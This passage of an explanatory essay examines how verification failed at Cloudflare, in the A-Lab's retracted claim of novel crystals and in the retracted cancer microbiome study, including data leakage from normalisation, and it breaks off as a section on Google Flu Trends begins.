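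Cloudflare's most important repair is probably Snapstone, which wasn't on Prince's list. The system releases configuration changes gradually, monitors their effects and reverses any that cause errors. The company says a repeat of the November fault would now affect only a small percentage of traffic before Snapstone detected it. Cloudflare has also banned "unwrap" from nearly all of its code outside tests and uses AI reviewers to flag violations. More than 200 staff took part in an emergency drill on 7 April.

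Cloudflare is the only source for these claims, as no outside test of the repairs appears to have been published. Its blog lists no post-mortem newer than the May announcement, which is encouraging but weak evidence that the repairs work. By Prince's account, the network had gone more than six years without an outage this bad before November 2025, and the weaknesses were there for at least some of that time. Later reports of trouble don't show whether the repairs work. International Business Times reported a surge of user complaints on 3 September 2026, but Cloudflare denied any significant disruption. Cloudflare's *Firewall Configuration Delay* (2026), a status notice from 25 November, concerns slow updates to some customers' firewall rules, which is a different and much smaller problem.

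### The conditions on the feature file

The proxy had a stated limit of 200 features, and the file exceeded it. The proxy seems to have had no stated condition that each feature appear only once. Meeting that condition depended on the domain assumption that the query would return columns from only one database, which was true until 11:05 that morning. Prince acknowledges that people had assumed this in the past, but nothing in his account suggests that anyone had written it down where the engineers changing the permissions would find it.

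Cloudflare also appears to have had no rule for what should happen when scoring fails, and as a result the two proxies behaved differently. The evidence is good, since Cloudflare identified two places where the software should have let traffic through and didn't. But the company also called the old behaviour "incorrectly applied", so it may have had an internal policy that its engineers hadn't followed, in which case the requirement was violated rather than missing.

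Prince writes that Cloudflare had designed its systems to keep traffic flowing whatever failed. The outage violated that requirement, and no one outside the company has verified that the repaired network now meets it. Cloudflare could provide better evidence by sending a corrupt feature file to a small group of servers, with an outside observer present, and publishing the effects on the traffic and the scores.

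## The A-Lab and its claim of new materials

Cloudflare's staff noticed their failure within minutes because web pages stopped loading, but software can misread a scientific measurement without any visible sign, and the mistake can end up in a published paper. In November 2023, researchers at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory in California reported that their robotic laboratory, the A-Lab, had made 41 new materials in 17 days. Other chemists argued that none of them was new. In January 2026 the researchers published a correction, and they no longer claim that any of the materials was new to science.

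The A-Lab makes inorganic crystals such as oxides and phosphates, which are used in batteries, electronics and pigments. Basita Das, a materials scientist at MIT, told Dairaghi in *Move over ChatGPT, here come AI-generated crystals* that a chemist might produce one or two new materials in five years. Computers can predict them much faster. Google DeepMind alone has predicted up to 2.2 million stable crystals, so a laboratory that could make predicted crystals and check the results by itself would be very useful.

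### From a predicted compound to a verdict

In *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of inorganic materials*, Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues (2023) chose the lab's targets from the Materials Project, an open database of crystal structures and their computed energies. They selected stable or nearly stable compounds that the database marked as "theoretical", meaning they were not in the Inorganic Crystal Structure Database (ICSD), a catalogue of known crystals. They then removed any compound whose composition appeared in a standard handbook or in a collection of recipes from 24,000 publications. That left 432 candidates, of which 146 should survive contact with air. From these, the researchers chose the ones with readily available ingredients, 58 in the original paper and 57 after the correction.

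For each target, a model trained on published recipes looked for similar known materials and proposed up to five sets of starting powders. A second model proposed a temperature. Robots weighed and mixed the powders, heated them for four hours, ground up the product and measured its X-ray diffraction pattern.

X-ray diffraction works because a crystal consists of regularly spaced layers of atoms. The layers reflect X-rays strongly only at angles where the reflections from successive layers are in step:

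λ = 2d sin θ

Here λ is the wavelength of the X-rays, d is the distance between layers, and θ is the angle at which the X-rays strike them. Instruments record 2θ, the angle by which the beam changes direction. The measurement produces a series of peaks whose positions depend on the distances between layers and whose heights depend on which atoms are in the layers. Chemists call each crystalline substance in a powder a phase, and a powder with three phases produces three overlapping sets of peaks.

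A neural network identified the phases in each sample. The researchers trained a separate network for each target, using simulated patterns for the target and for known crystals that shared its elements. They ran the network 100 times with half its connections switched off at random and accepted the most frequent answer.

A second program then checked this answer by Rietveld refinement, which means fitting a model of the crystal structures to the measured pattern. The program calculates the pattern that the named phases should produce, then adjusts the layer spacings, grain sizes and proportions of the phases to bring it closer to the measurement. The usual measure of the remaining mismatch is

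R_wp = √[ Σ w (y_measured − y_calculated)² / Σ w y_measured² ]

where y is the X-ray intensity at each angle and w gives more weight to the more precise readings. A chemist normally decides what to adjust and when to stop. At the A-Lab, a learned agent made these decisions, and its training rewarded it for reducing R_wp.

If the target made up more than half of the product by weight, the lab stopped. Otherwise, another algorithm used the results to plan a better recipe. This worked well for CaFe₂P₂O₉, a calcium iron phosphate. The first recipes produced glass, and versions heated to lower temperatures produced two compounds that had little energy left to react with each other. The algorithm tried a different pair of ingredients, which formed a more reactive intermediate, and the yield reached 75%.

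### Forty-three products and four kinds of error

The original paper reported success with 41 of 58 targets, or 71%, according to Chemistry World (2024). Staff made two more by regrinding a sample or using a higher temperature, for a total of 43.

Robert Palgrave, a materials chemist at University College London, soon criticised the analysis on social media, and Leslie Schoop of Princeton University suggested that they examine it together. The result was *Challenges in High-Throughput Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis* (2024), in which Leeman, Liu and colleagues went through all 43 products and concluded that none was new. They accepted that the lab had probably made three of the predicted compounds, but other chemists had already reported all three.

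They counted errors in the 36 products that the A-Lab's researchers had classed as full successes. (The other seven contained less than 50% of the target.)

| Error | Products affected, out of 36 |
|---|---|
| The calculated pattern fits so badly that it can't support any conclusion | 18 |
| The researchers fitted a different structure from the one predicted | 8 |
| The prediction is an ordered version of a known disordered compound, and nothing shows that the product is ordered | 24 |
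| The lab made the predicted compound, but it was already in the ICSD | 3 |

Many products had more than one error, and only CaFe₂P₂O₉ had none. The 24 products in the third row are the basis for the finding that two thirds of the successes were probably known disordered compounds.

### Order and disorder in magnesium nickel oxide

The difference between an ordered and a disordered compound is easiest to see in Mg₃NiO₄, one of the two targets that staff finished by hand. Its atoms are arranged as in table salt, with magnesium in three quarters of the places where salt has sodium and nickel in the other quarter.

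In the structure the Materials Project predicted, every nickel atom has a fixed place. Layers whose metal atoms are all magnesium alternate with layers whose metal atoms are half magnesium and half nickel. In the disordered version, the two metals are scattered at random, so every layer has the same average composition.

This changes the diffraction pattern. In the ordered crystal, the arrangement repeats every second layer, a distance of about 4.20 ångströms (an ångström is a ten-billionth of a metre). With X-rays of the usual wavelength, 1.54 ångströms, the formula predicts a peak at

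2θ = 2 × arcsin(1.54 / (2 × 4.20)) ≈ 21.1°

In the disordered crystal, every layer is the same on average, so the repeat distance is only 2.10 ångströms. Reflections from neighbouring layers cancel at 21.1°, so the peak there disappears.

The A-Lab's measured pattern had no peak at 21.1°. Leeman and colleagues therefore concluded that the sample was an ordinary mixed crystal of magnesium oxide and nickel oxide, which chemists call a solid solution. The spacing supports this. Pure magnesium oxide repeats every 4.214 ångströms and the comparable form of nickel oxide every 4.1718. The structure file for the A-Lab's sample gives 4.2031. If the spacing changes in proportion to the composition, the nickel share is

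(4.2140 − 4.2031) / (4.2140 − 4.1718) ≈ 0.26

That is very close to the quarter the recipe called for. The lab had mixed the right elements in the right proportions and made a crystal with the right overall shape, but chemists had studied that crystal for decades.

Atomic order is easy to detect in Mg₃NiO₄ because nickel has many more electrons than magnesium and scatters X-rays much more strongly. Tin and antimony scatter X-rays almost equally, so the predicted ordered compound Sn₂Sb₂Pb₄O₁₃ and its known disordered form have almost the same diffraction pattern, and the A-Lab could not tell them apart from its measurement. For another target, MgV₄Cu₃O₁₄, the peak that would have revealed the order is at 9.3°, but the lab's scans started at 10°.

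Leeman and colleagues argue that in such cases a known compound explains the measurement equally well, so there is no reason to claim a new one. They haven't shown that the lab failed to make the ordered compound. They had to reconstruct the data from published graphs, and they say their own fits could be improved. They refitted only some of the patterns in detail, and for many others they found known compounds with similar peaks. They therefore make a stronger case that the evidence was inadequate than they do about what each sample contained.

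Whether the atoms are ordered matters to anyone who wants to use the material, because order can change how a crystal conducts electricity, responds to magnets or speeds up reactions. The disordered compound might therefore lack the properties predicted for the ordered one.

### How the lab decided what was new

The researchers treated a compound as new if the Materials Project listed it as theoretical and their other sources did not contain its composition. But the Materials Project contains no disordered compounds, because the usual calculations can't put a fraction of an atom in one place. A disordered crystal in the ICSD therefore had no exact equivalent in the Materials Project, and an ordered version of it could look like an undiscovered compound. All five of the A-Lab's lead antimony oxides, including the tin one, had disordered versions in the ICSD that chemists had reported in the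 1980s. Leeman and colleagues add that many other known compounds, especially disordered ones, are missing from the ICSD.

The supplementary information to the corrected paper shows how much the check missed. In it, Szymanski and colleagues list the earlier research they found on each target. Counting the entries gives this result:

| Earlier research on the target | Targets reported as made | Targets not made | Share made |
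|---|---|---|---|
| The same or a related compound | 38 | 6 | 86% |
| None found | 4 | 9 | 31% |

The 42 targets in the "made" column include two that staff finished by hand and four that the researchers later called inconclusive. The 38 with earlier reports are not all exact duplicates, because some of those reports describe only a similar composition. The lab still succeeded far more often with compounds that chemists already knew how to make, or similar ones, so its overall success rate is a poor guide to how it would do with truly unknown compounds. The four with no earlier report were also among the least convincing. Leeman and colleagues considered the fits for three of them too poor to count as evidence, and the fourth has almost the same pattern as a known nickel phosphate.

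"None was new" is slightly harsh for CaFe₂P₂O₉, the lab's best-supported product. The compound exists in nature as the mineral crocobelonite, which mineralogists described in a 2023 publication, after the A-Lab's researchers had submitted their paper. It was known by the time the paper came out, but the researchers could not have found the description when they chose their targets.

### A test that looked for confirmation

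A list of known materials will always be incomplete, so the laboratory also needed to check whether a known material could explain each sample's measurement. Leeman and colleagues say the candidates should include leftover ingredients and any known compound that might realistically form under the same conditions. They call looking only for evidence in favour of a hypothesis a "positive testing strategy", and consider it inadequate in a field with so many known materials.

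The A-Lab's neural network could choose known compounds instead of the target. But the refinement program then fitted only the phases the network had identified, and the published procedure did not require it to fit an alternative explanation and compare the two. When the automated fit was poor and staff suspected disorder, they tried a disordered version of the target and still counted a good fit as a success. This often improved the match by removing the one feature that distinguished the target from a known material.

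A low R_wp was not enough to settle the matter either. A slightly wrong shape for a tall peak, which may be harmless, can raise R_wp as much as a small peak missing from the model, which can mean that the sample contains something else. For Mg₃NiO₄, whether the material was new depended entirely on one peak.

The tests of the refinement agent also gave little evidence of how it would perform on the A-Lab's targets. Szymanski and colleagues trained it on eight patterns, all from samples of the same lithium manganese oxide. They tested it on three mixtures of lithium carbonate and manganese dioxide, and its estimates of the proportions were reasonably accurate. The lab then used it on targets that together contained 33 different elements, and many of these targets were in products with several phases.

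Measuring the elemental composition of the samples would have helped in some cases, because X-ray diffraction reveals structure but gives only indirect information about which elements are present. Many chemical societies require authors who report a new material to measure its composition as well. The supplementary information includes a map of the elements in one sample, but the researchers made it to find out why a recipe had failed. It showed that much of the phosphorus had evaporated.

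### The reply and the correction

Gerbrand Ceder, who led the project with Yan Zeng, replied on LinkedIn in December 2023 with more data, which he said confirmed that the lab had made the compounds. Chemistry World quotes him as accepting that a human could produce a "higher-quality refinement", but saying that the aim was to show what an autonomous laboratory could do. His point about the aim is a fair defence of an experiment in automation, but it does not establish whether 41 new materials exist.

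Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues published a formal correction, *Author Correction*, more than two years after the paper. They wrote that they had meant the materials were new to the prediction platform, "not necessarily new to science", and changed the end of the paper's title from "novel materials" to "inorganic materials". They also removed Zn₂Cr₃FeO₈ from the study because they had mistakenly included it in the training data, an example of data leakage that meant the compound was not new even to the platform.

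This left 40 reported successes, and the researchers reanalysed their diffraction patterns by hand. They confirmed 36 and judged four inconclusive, because known phases had patterns too similar to the target's. Independent reviewers assessed the new analysis. The corrected success rate is 36 of 57, or 63%. (The 36 products in the earlier table of errors are a different group.) Dairaghi describes the result as a 12% rate of misattribution, which seems to count the drop from 41 to 36. The four inconclusive results are 10% of the 40, and they were not shown to be misattributed.

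The correction deals with some of the criticisms much better than others.

| Criticism | Response in the corrected paper |
|---|---|
| The materials were not new | The researchers no longer claim that they were new to science, and they list earlier reports |
| Nobody had ruled out known alternatives | Staff looked for known phases that could explain each pattern and compared their fit with the target's |
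| Nothing showed that the atoms were in order | Ordered and partially disordered versions both count as successes |
| The samples were impure | Many samples contain "prominent byproducts", and confirmation does not imply high purity |
| The automated analysis was unreliable | It may misjudge mixtures but is "generally reliable" in identifying the main phase |
| Nobody had measured the elements in the products | For suspected solid solutions, staff estimated the composition from the layer spacing |

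The second response is the strongest. According to the corrected paper, staff could get a satisfactory fit for each of the 36 confirmed products only by including the target. The original procedure lacked this comparison between fits with and without the target. However, people made the comparison afterwards, and it played no part in the lab's own decisions.

The third response removes the objection by changing what counts as success. A target now counts as "confirmed" if the sample contains a crystal with its composition and basic structure, whether or not the atoms have the predicted order. The correction's claim about 36 compounds and the finding that most were known disordered materials can therefore both be true.

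Whether the A-Lab made Ba₂ZrSnO₆ depends on what counts as success. Leeman and colleagues fitted the sample's diffraction pattern with four known phases. One of them, about 21% of the sample, had the target's composition but with disordered zirconium and tin. If their fit is right, the sample contained a disordered version of the target, but this was not the main product, the predicted ordered crystal or a new material.

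The corrected paper still says that the high success rate shows that computer predictions can identify materials that a laboratory can make. Making compositions that chemists had already made is a weak test of those predictions, and a disordered product doesn't confirm the predicted arrangement of atoms. A one-sentence summary in the PubMed Central copy also still includes the old claim of 41 novel compounds from 58 targets.

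### Dara and the search for rival explanations

Several of the A-Lab's researchers have since helped to build software that addresses the problem of alternatives. *Dara* (Fei, McDermott and colleagues, 2025) describes how the software searches for every plausible combination of known phases that fits a pattern and, if several fit about equally well, reports them all.

It starts with a list of crystals that contain only elements in the sample. It compares each crystal's expected peaks with the measured ones and gives it a score:

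score = (matched + wrong height − 0.1 × missing − 0.5 × extra) / total measured intensity

Each term is the combined intensity of a group of peaks. "Missing" peaks are in the measurement but not in the crystal's expected pattern. Their penalty is small because another phase in the sample may produce them. "Extra" peaks are in the crystal's expected pattern but not in the measurement. Their penalty is five times as large because adding another phase can't account for their absence. The 21.1° peak of ordered Mg₃NiO₄ would count as extra.

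Dara runs a Rietveld refinement on the most promising crystals, then tries adding phases to each one at a time, up to a total of five. It stops when the fit no longer improves enough. It groups crystals with nearly identical patterns and shows the user the whole group. If both versions of the tin compound were on the starting list, Dara should present them together, which would give a chemist reason not to announce the ordered one.

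In one sample made from six elements, Dara found four explanations with R_wp between 2.20% and 2.33%. All four included the same two main phases but differed in the third, such as silicon dioxide or a cobalt aluminium oxide. Each of these third phases could account for the same peak near 36.5°. A program that reported only the best fit would have named one of them because of a tiny difference in R_wp.

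Fei and colleagues compared Dara with Jade, a widely used commercial program. They tested both first on mixtures of known powders, for which they knew the right answers, and then on products of real reactions in the A-Lab.

| Test, with 20 samples in each | Dara | Jade | Human expert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known mixtures, 2-minute scan: all phases correct | 18 | 16 | Not tested |
| Known mixtures, 8-minute scan: all phases correct | 20 | 18 | Not tested |
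| Reaction products: all peaks explained | 15 | 7 | 16 |

The results for known mixtures are the most trustworthy, but a lead of two samples out of 20 is small. The lead is much larger for the reaction products, which are closer to the lab's normal work. But nobody knew for certain what those samples contained, so the researchers counted how often each method explained all the peaks. A wrong combination of phases can do that too, as the A-Lab dispute showed. The expert had also seen Dara's suggestions, so the close agreement between the two is weaker evidence than if the expert had worked independently.

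These tests compared Dara with Jade, so they don't show how much Dara improves on the A-Lab's original software. A more direct test would be to run Dara on the disputed patterns from 2023 and count how often it lists the known compounds that Leeman and colleagues proposed.

Dara also depends on its list of known crystals. It failed to identify a family of disordered lithium manganese titanium oxides because the ICSD had no reference structure for them. In other samples it suggested pure lithium or sodium, which would react quickly in air, because their simple patterns are easy to match. For ambiguous results, Fei and colleagues recommend further measurements, such as mapping the elements. Mapping could distinguish silicon dioxide from a cobalt compound, but it couldn't show whether tin and antimony atoms are ordered, because the ordered and disordered versions contain the same elements in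 the same proportions. For some pairs of metals, neutron diffraction can reveal order that X-rays miss.

By July 2025, Dara had analysed 2,453 patterns for the Berkeley group and its collaborators, taking a median of 89 seconds each. A scan takes several minutes, so the lab can look for alternative interpretations without slowing down much. It still needs a person or a second instrument to choose between them.

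### Requirements for a claim of discovery

The 2023 paper claimed that the materials were novel. The researchers had not verified that they were new to science, because they had checked only sources that left out many disordered compounds. This requirement was also violated, and the corrected paper's list of earlier reports is good evidence because it comes from the researchers themselves. They later said they had meant only that each material was new to the platform. One material, Zn₂Cr₃FeO₈, violated this weaker requirement, and the others met it.

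The published procedure did not require comparing the target's fit with that of known alternatives before declaring success. It also did not require showing that the atoms were in the predicted order, although for many targets this was the only difference from a known compound. Both requirements therefore appear to have been absent, and the evidence for this is better than in most of the other cases because the researchers published their methods in detail.

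The accuracy of the automated refinement was unverified for nearly all the materials the lab used it on. The manual reanalysis supports most of the lab's identifications, but only if disordered products count as successes. It doesn't establish how often the lab would be right about a compound that nobody has made before. To measure that, the researchers could test the lab on unlabeled samples, including known disordered compounds and deliberate failures, and count how many it reports as new.

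## The cancer microbiome study and leakage from data preparation

In March 2020, *Nature* published a cancer study by Gregory Poore, Rob Knight and colleagues at the University of California San Diego, who had searched genetic data from tumours for traces of bacteria and viruses. They reported that nearly every type of cancer had its own mix of microbes, and that a model could identify the cancer from that mix with almost perfect accuracy. But they had made errors while preparing the data for the model, an earlier stage than at the A-Lab, where software and people misinterpreted sound X-ray measurements. *Nature* retracted the paper in 2024.

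The idea was reasonable because doctors already knew that a virus causes cervical cancer and a bacterium causes stomach cancer. If other tumours also contained distinctive microbes, and some of the microbes' DNA reached the blood, a blood test might find cancers early.

### From tumour DNA to a diagnosis

The data came from The Cancer Genome Atlas, an American archive of DNA and RNA sequences from thousands of patients. A sequencing machine produces millions of short fragments, called reads, and in a tumour sample nearly all of them are human. Poore and colleagues took the reads that the archive's analysis had not matched to the human genome. They used a program called Kraken to compare these reads with a database of about 60,000 microbial genomes and find exact matches at least 31 letters long. This produced a table of read counts for 1,993 genera (groups of related species) across 17,625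 samples.

Different laboratories can get different counts from identical samples, which is called a batch effect. To reduce this effect, the researchers adjusted the counts with a normalisation method called Voom-SNM, then trained their classifiers on the adjusted values.

Gihawi, Ge and colleagues (2023), in *Major data analysis errors invalidate cancer microbiome findings*, summarise the results they dispute. The original researchers reported a microbial signature for 32 of 33 cancer types. They also reported that they could tell tumours from normal tissue in 15 types and identify 20 types from blood, and that most of their models were 95% to 100% accurate.

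By the time of the retraction, the paper had 610 citations, according to Retraction Watch's *All authors agree to retraction of Nature article linking microbial DNA* (2024). Researchers had downloaded its data for more than a dozen studies that looked for further links between microbes and cancer, such as microbes that predict how long a patient will live. The paper was also key to the founding of Micronoma, a company that developed a blood test to sort lung nodules into high and low risk of cancer.

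In January 2023 the US Food and Drug Administration gave the test a "breakthrough device" designation (Targeted Oncology, *FDA Grants Breakthrough Device Designation to OncobiotaLUNG Assay for Lung Cancer Detection*, 2023). The designation offers faster review and is not an approval, but Micronoma's announcement of it described the test as having "proven effectiveness".

### Human DNA under bacterial names

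Leftover reads can be human rather than microbial, because the matching software misses some human reads and the human reference genomes that the archive used had gaps. Gihawi and colleagues compared the leftover reads from three cancer types with a newer, complete human genome and found that the samples still contained an average of 1.4 to 3.3 million human reads each.

Those reads distorted the results because the microbial database included many draft genomes, which are unfinished, and some of them contain stretches of human DNA mislabelled as bacterial. The database did not include the human genome, so a human read could match a mislabelled stretch and be counted as bacterial, with no human entry to match instead.

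In 156 bladder samples, the original counts averaged 560,000 *Streptococcus* reads per sample. Gihawi and colleagues removed more human reads, used a database with finished bacterial genomes and the human genome, and found an average of 36.

They also tested the explanation on one bladder tumour. They compared its leftover reads with all 10,270 *Streptococcus* genomes available in 2016, including drafts, and got about 1.43 million matches, about 98% of which also matched human DNA. When they added the human genome to the database and changed nothing else, the number of matches fell to 10,792.

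The original team replied in *Robustness of cancer microbiome signals over a broad range of methodological variation* (Sepich-Poore, McDonald and colleagues, 2024). They objected that the critics had never examined the database itself. Their own check found human DNA in only 583 of its 59,963 genomes, about 1%. They attributed the lower counts to the newer human reference genome, and said they could not reasonably have been expected to use it because it did not exist in 2020.

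That is a fair defence of the researchers, up to a point (they could have put an older human genome in the database), but it doesn't make the counts correct. A small share of contaminated genomes can still cause a large error, because nearly every patient has the same stretch of human DNA, and reads from every sample can match it. The check was also incomplete. A more sensitive tool, which the team ran on a second, smaller database from the original study, found 229 contaminated genomes where the first tool had found 114. The team had also classed 2.5% of all the archive's reads as microbial in 2020, but only 0.08% in a later study that removed more human DNA.

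A stronger reply was that they had deleted all 145 genera linked to a contaminated genome and the classifiers still worked about equally well. If so, something other than the inflated counts made the classifiers accurate.

### How a column of zeros can name a cancer

The critics' second finding offers an explanation. Suppose hospital A contributed only adrenal tumours to an archive and hospital B only bladder tumours, and none of the tumours contains a certain virus. A program meant to correct for differences between hospitals might shift all of A's values by one amount and all of B's by another. The values in this table are invented.

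| Tumour | Hospital | Cancer | Raw reads of the virus | Value after normalisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | Adrenal | 0 | 3.08 |
| 2 | A | Adrenal | 0 | 3.08 |
| 3 | B | Bladder | 0 | 3.21 |
| 4 | B | Bladder | 0 | 3.21 |

A classifier can only guess from the raw reads, since they are all the same. It can learn the rule "below 3.1 means adrenal" from the normalised values and classify all four tumours correctly. The rule would be useless for a patient at a third hospital, but a test on a random held-out part of the archive would not expose this, because the rule would also work well on more tumours from the same two hospitals.

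Something similar happened with *Hepandensovirus*, which infects shrimp. Of the 17,625 samples, 17,624 had no reads from it and one had two. After normalisation, 71 of the 79 samples of adrenocortical carcinoma, a rare adrenal cancer, had exactly the same value, 3.078874655. Only 77 of the other samples had a value that low. A rule that flags this value or lower therefore has a sensitivity of 90% (71 of 79) and a positive predictive value of 48% (71 of 148), although only 0.4% of the samples are of this cancer. *Hepandensovirus* was the most important feature in one version of the classifier for this cancer.

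One odd virus could be an accident, so Gihawi and colleagues ran a broader test. They selected samples and genera for which every raw count was zero, then filled in the normalised values from the original study. The resulting table covered 12,803 tumours and 66 genera and contained no information about microbes. They used the original team's code to train a classifier on this table for each of 32 cancers. The median sensitivity was 94% and the median specificity 90%. For 14 of the 32 cancers, the AUROC matched or exceeded the original paper's.

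I find this the most convincing evidence in the dispute, because no real microbe could have produced those results.

Nobody has established which step introduced the pattern. Gihawi and colleagues suggest that it may have been supervised normalisation, which *Supervised normalisation can bias microbiome analyses* describes as batch correction that takes the variable of interest, here the type of cancer, as an input. Sepich-Poore and colleagues answer that they never gave the program the cancer type. They acknowledge that cancer types were unevenly spread across hospitals and sequencing centres, and that correcting for hospital and centre could in theory have introduced information about cancer type indirectly, as in the example of the two hospitals, but they consider the practical effect minimal.

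Aaron Thomason proposed another cause in a comment on Retraction Watch's report. He says that the published code had marked 58 uninformative genera for removal, including the shrimp virus, but that they had stayed in the data. He posted scripts to support this claim, but his analysis has not been peer-reviewed.

### The defence, and what it can rule out

Sepich-Poore and colleagues responded to the criticism of normalisation by splitting the data by sequencing centre and training separate models on each centre's raw and normalised values. The raw-data and normalised-data models had equivalent AUROCs and relied on similar genera. The raw values had not been through Voom-SNM, so the method can't have created whatever signal the raw-data models used.

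But the signal in the raw data may not come from microbes in tumours, because even within one sequencing centre, samples of different cancers could have come from different hospitals, each with its own contamination. The comparison also doesn't explain the result with zeros. Both findings can be true if the raw data contained some differences between cancers and normalisation added artificial ones.

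The team also ran control tests in which they scrambled the cancer labels or shuffled the counts, and performance dropped for both raw and normalised data. The drop shows that the models were not succeeding by pure chance. But these tests can't distinguish a real signal from a false one, because scrambling the labels would break the link between adrenal cancer and the value 3.078874655 just as it would break a link with a real bacterium.

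Their largest effort was to repeat the study with better methods. They removed human reads again, using several newer human genomes, and kept only microbes with a known link to humans, exempting viruses, for which such links are poorly documented. They tried both the critics' software and database and a cleaned database of their own, and replaced Voom-SNM with a method designed for microbiome data. The average AUROC for telling one cancer type from another in tumour DNA was 0.97 with the critics' software and 0.95 with their own database. They also pointed out that the critics had declared the link between microbes and cancer types "a fiction" without checking whether their own corrected counts differed between cancers.

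These results deserve more weight than the defence of the original numbers, but they are less consistent for telling tumours from normal tissue, a task closer to diagnosis. For lung adenocarcinoma, a common lung cancer, the models did no better than chance in either re-analysis. For another lung cancer and one kidney cancer, they beat chance in one re-analysis but not the other. Every sample also came from the same archive, so the re-analyses could repeat any confounding between cancer type and hospital in it.

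### The retraction and the dispute since

*Nature* retracted the paper on 26 June 2024 with the agreement of all its authors. The editors had asked experts to review the criticism and the response. According to the retraction notice, reprinted by Retraction Watch, the review confirmed that "some of the findings" were affected and that the corresponding conclusions were no longer supported. The critics had gone further, claiming that either error was enough to invalidate the whole study. Knight said through a university spokesperson that the retraction was warranted but the main conclusions were true, according to *Cancer blood test concepts may be based on flawed science* in Becker's Hospital Review.

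At least one later paper, which used the data to predict patients' survival and response to drugs, was retracted. Hermida, Gertz and Ruppin explain in *Retraction Note* that they could not reproduce their results when they re-analysed their data with updated software. This counts against the view that better methods leave the findings intact, although predicting survival is a different and probably harder task than telling cancers apart.

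The argument over normalisation continued into 2025. George Austin and Tal Korem, who both co-wrote the 2024 defence, argued that a transformation can reasonably give zeros different values in different diseases. Their argument has some merit, since finding no trace of a microbe among a million reads is better evidence of its absence than finding none among a thousand. Salzberg (2025), in *Reply to Austin and Korem*, did not object to the theory but said that it did not affect his group's results. He challenged them to replicate one of their examples, a link between kidney cancer and *Thiorhodospira*, a bacterium that he says lives only in a Siberian soda lake.

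Some of the critics have since recounted the microbes in 5,734 samples from 25 types of cancer. *Comprehensive analysis of microbial content in whole-genome sequencing samples* reports that most of the earlier counts were greatly inflated, often by a factor of more than 1,000. The dispute also extends to a 2022 study of fungi in tumours, which shared some researchers and methods with the microbiome study. The fungi researchers maintain that they have dealt with the concerns, according to *Demography-dependent variability in the human tumor mycobiome*, a 2026 paper.

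Few researchers seem to doubt that some tumours contain microbes. *The new microbiome on the block*, a 2025 overview, cites decades of experimental evidence for them in at least a limited number of tumour types, but accepts that conflicting computer analyses have raised doubts. *Interkingdom microbiome physiology in colorectal cancer*, a 2026 review, explains that contamination matters much less in stool, which is full of microbes, than in tumours and blood, which contain little microbial DNA. *Rethinking the tumor microbiome*, also from 2026, is more optimistic about the clinical potential but treats the retraction as a warning about rigour. None of these papers establishes the stronger 2020 claim that nearly every cancer has a microbial signature clear enough to diagnose it.

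### Leakage in other fields

The pattern in the normalised values is a form of data leakage. *Leakage and the reproducibility crisis in machine-learning-based science* (Kapoor and Narayanan, 2023) collects reports of leakage from many fields and sorts them into eight types. The examples about blood pressure, tissue images and autism come from studies it cites.

| Type of leakage | Example |
|---|---|
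| No separate test data | Scoring a model on the cases it learned from |
| Preparing training and test data together | Generating extra copies of rare cases before splitting the data, so that copies end up on both sides |
| Choosing features with the test data included | Picking the 20 genes that best separate all the patients, then testing on some of those patients |
| Duplicates | The same record in both training and test data |
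| Features that give away the answer | Using blood pressure drugs to predict high blood pressure |
| Test data from before the training data | Training on 2015 and "predicting" 2010 |
| Related cases in training and test data | Tissue images from one patient on both sides |
| Unrepresentative test cases | Leaving out borderline cases of autism, which are the hardest to diagnose |

The Epic Sepsis Model's use of doctors' orders resembles the blood pressure example. The cancer study fits the same row, because a normalised zero could reveal the cancer type. It also fits the row about preparing data together, because the normalised table covered all the samples. AI Snake Oil's *Introducing the REFORMS checklist for ML-based science* also describes leakage in a 2020 *Nature* cancer paper with over 600 citations.

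Kapoor and Narayanan's 2023 survey found leakage in 294 papers across 17 fields. Their project page at Princeton University, *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science*, gives the latest count, from May 2024, as 648 papers in 30 fields. These totals depend on which papers have been checked, so they don't measure the share of all research with leakage. One review of legal research found problems in 156 of 171 papers, which account for almost a quarter of the 648. A review of brain imaging found them in 18 of 122. AI as Normal Technology's *Scientists should use AI as a tool, not an oracle* calls the total a likely "vast underestimate". That seems right, because most reviewers read only the papers, not the code.

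Kapoor and Narayanan also examined code themselves, in research on predicting civil wars. Of the 12 papers they reviewed, four claimed that complex models were much better than logistic regression, which political scientists had used for decades. All four papers had leakage. Once the pair corrected it, the complex models did not perform substantively better than logistic regression.

In one of the four papers, the researchers had filled in missing values using the training and test data together. If the program uses a civil war to estimate a country's missing income for that year, the estimate contains information about the war. Two of the other papers then reused this dataset, much as later cancer researchers downloaded the normalised microbe counts. The fourth used proxies for the outcome as inputs. According to Princeton University, nobody could have caught any of these errors by reading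 the papers.

### New hospitals, traceable steps and raw values

To work as a diagnostic test, the classifiers needed to recognise cancers in patients from hospitals that had contributed nothing to the archive. This has not been verified for the claim about 33 cancers. Sepich-Poore and colleagues cite other groups that found distinctive microbes in separate collections of tumours, one of which used 811 contamination controls. Those findings support the biological claim but don't test the classifiers. A better test would exclude from training all data from some hospitals that had each contributed several types of cancer, then check whether the model could tell those cancers apart.

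The classifiers relied on the domain assumption that the prepared values reflected microbes in the samples. The original team tried to protect this assumption by keeping the cancer type out of the normalisation, but leaving the variable out was not enough, as with race in the care-management algorithm. The classifiers that worked on zeros are strong evidence that the preparation violated the broader requirement to add no information about the answer.

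The researchers deserve credit for publishing their raw counts, normalised values and code, without which the critics could not have found the errors. Even with this material, Gihawi and colleagues couldn't identify the faulty step. The researchers appear not to have been required to save the data after each stage of preparation. With those files, someone could have looked for the first one in which values that had all been zero were no longer equal.

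It also seems that nobody checked the results against the raw values. Sepich-Poore and colleagues now strongly recommend comparing results from corrected and uncorrected data within each batch. A simpler test would use only features whose raw values are all zero, for which the correct result is known in advance to be an AUROC of about 0.5. This test needed no new samples, and any of the groups that downloaded both the raw and corrected tables could have run it.

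## Google Flu Trends and the lack of ongoing checks

Google Flu Trends was a public website that used people's searches to estimate how much flu was going around. Google ran it from 2008 to 2015. Unlike the cancer classifiers, which nobody had shown to work on patients from new hospitals, it passed a test on new data, but its estimates still went badly wrong later.

The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) already tracked flu using reports of patients with flu-like illness from about 2,700 health-care centres, according to Nature's *When Google got flu wrong* (2013). But the CDC took one to two weeks to publish its figures, while Google needed only about a day. Early warning of an outbreak could give officials time to send extra vaccine to the right region.

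### Fifty million searches and one equation

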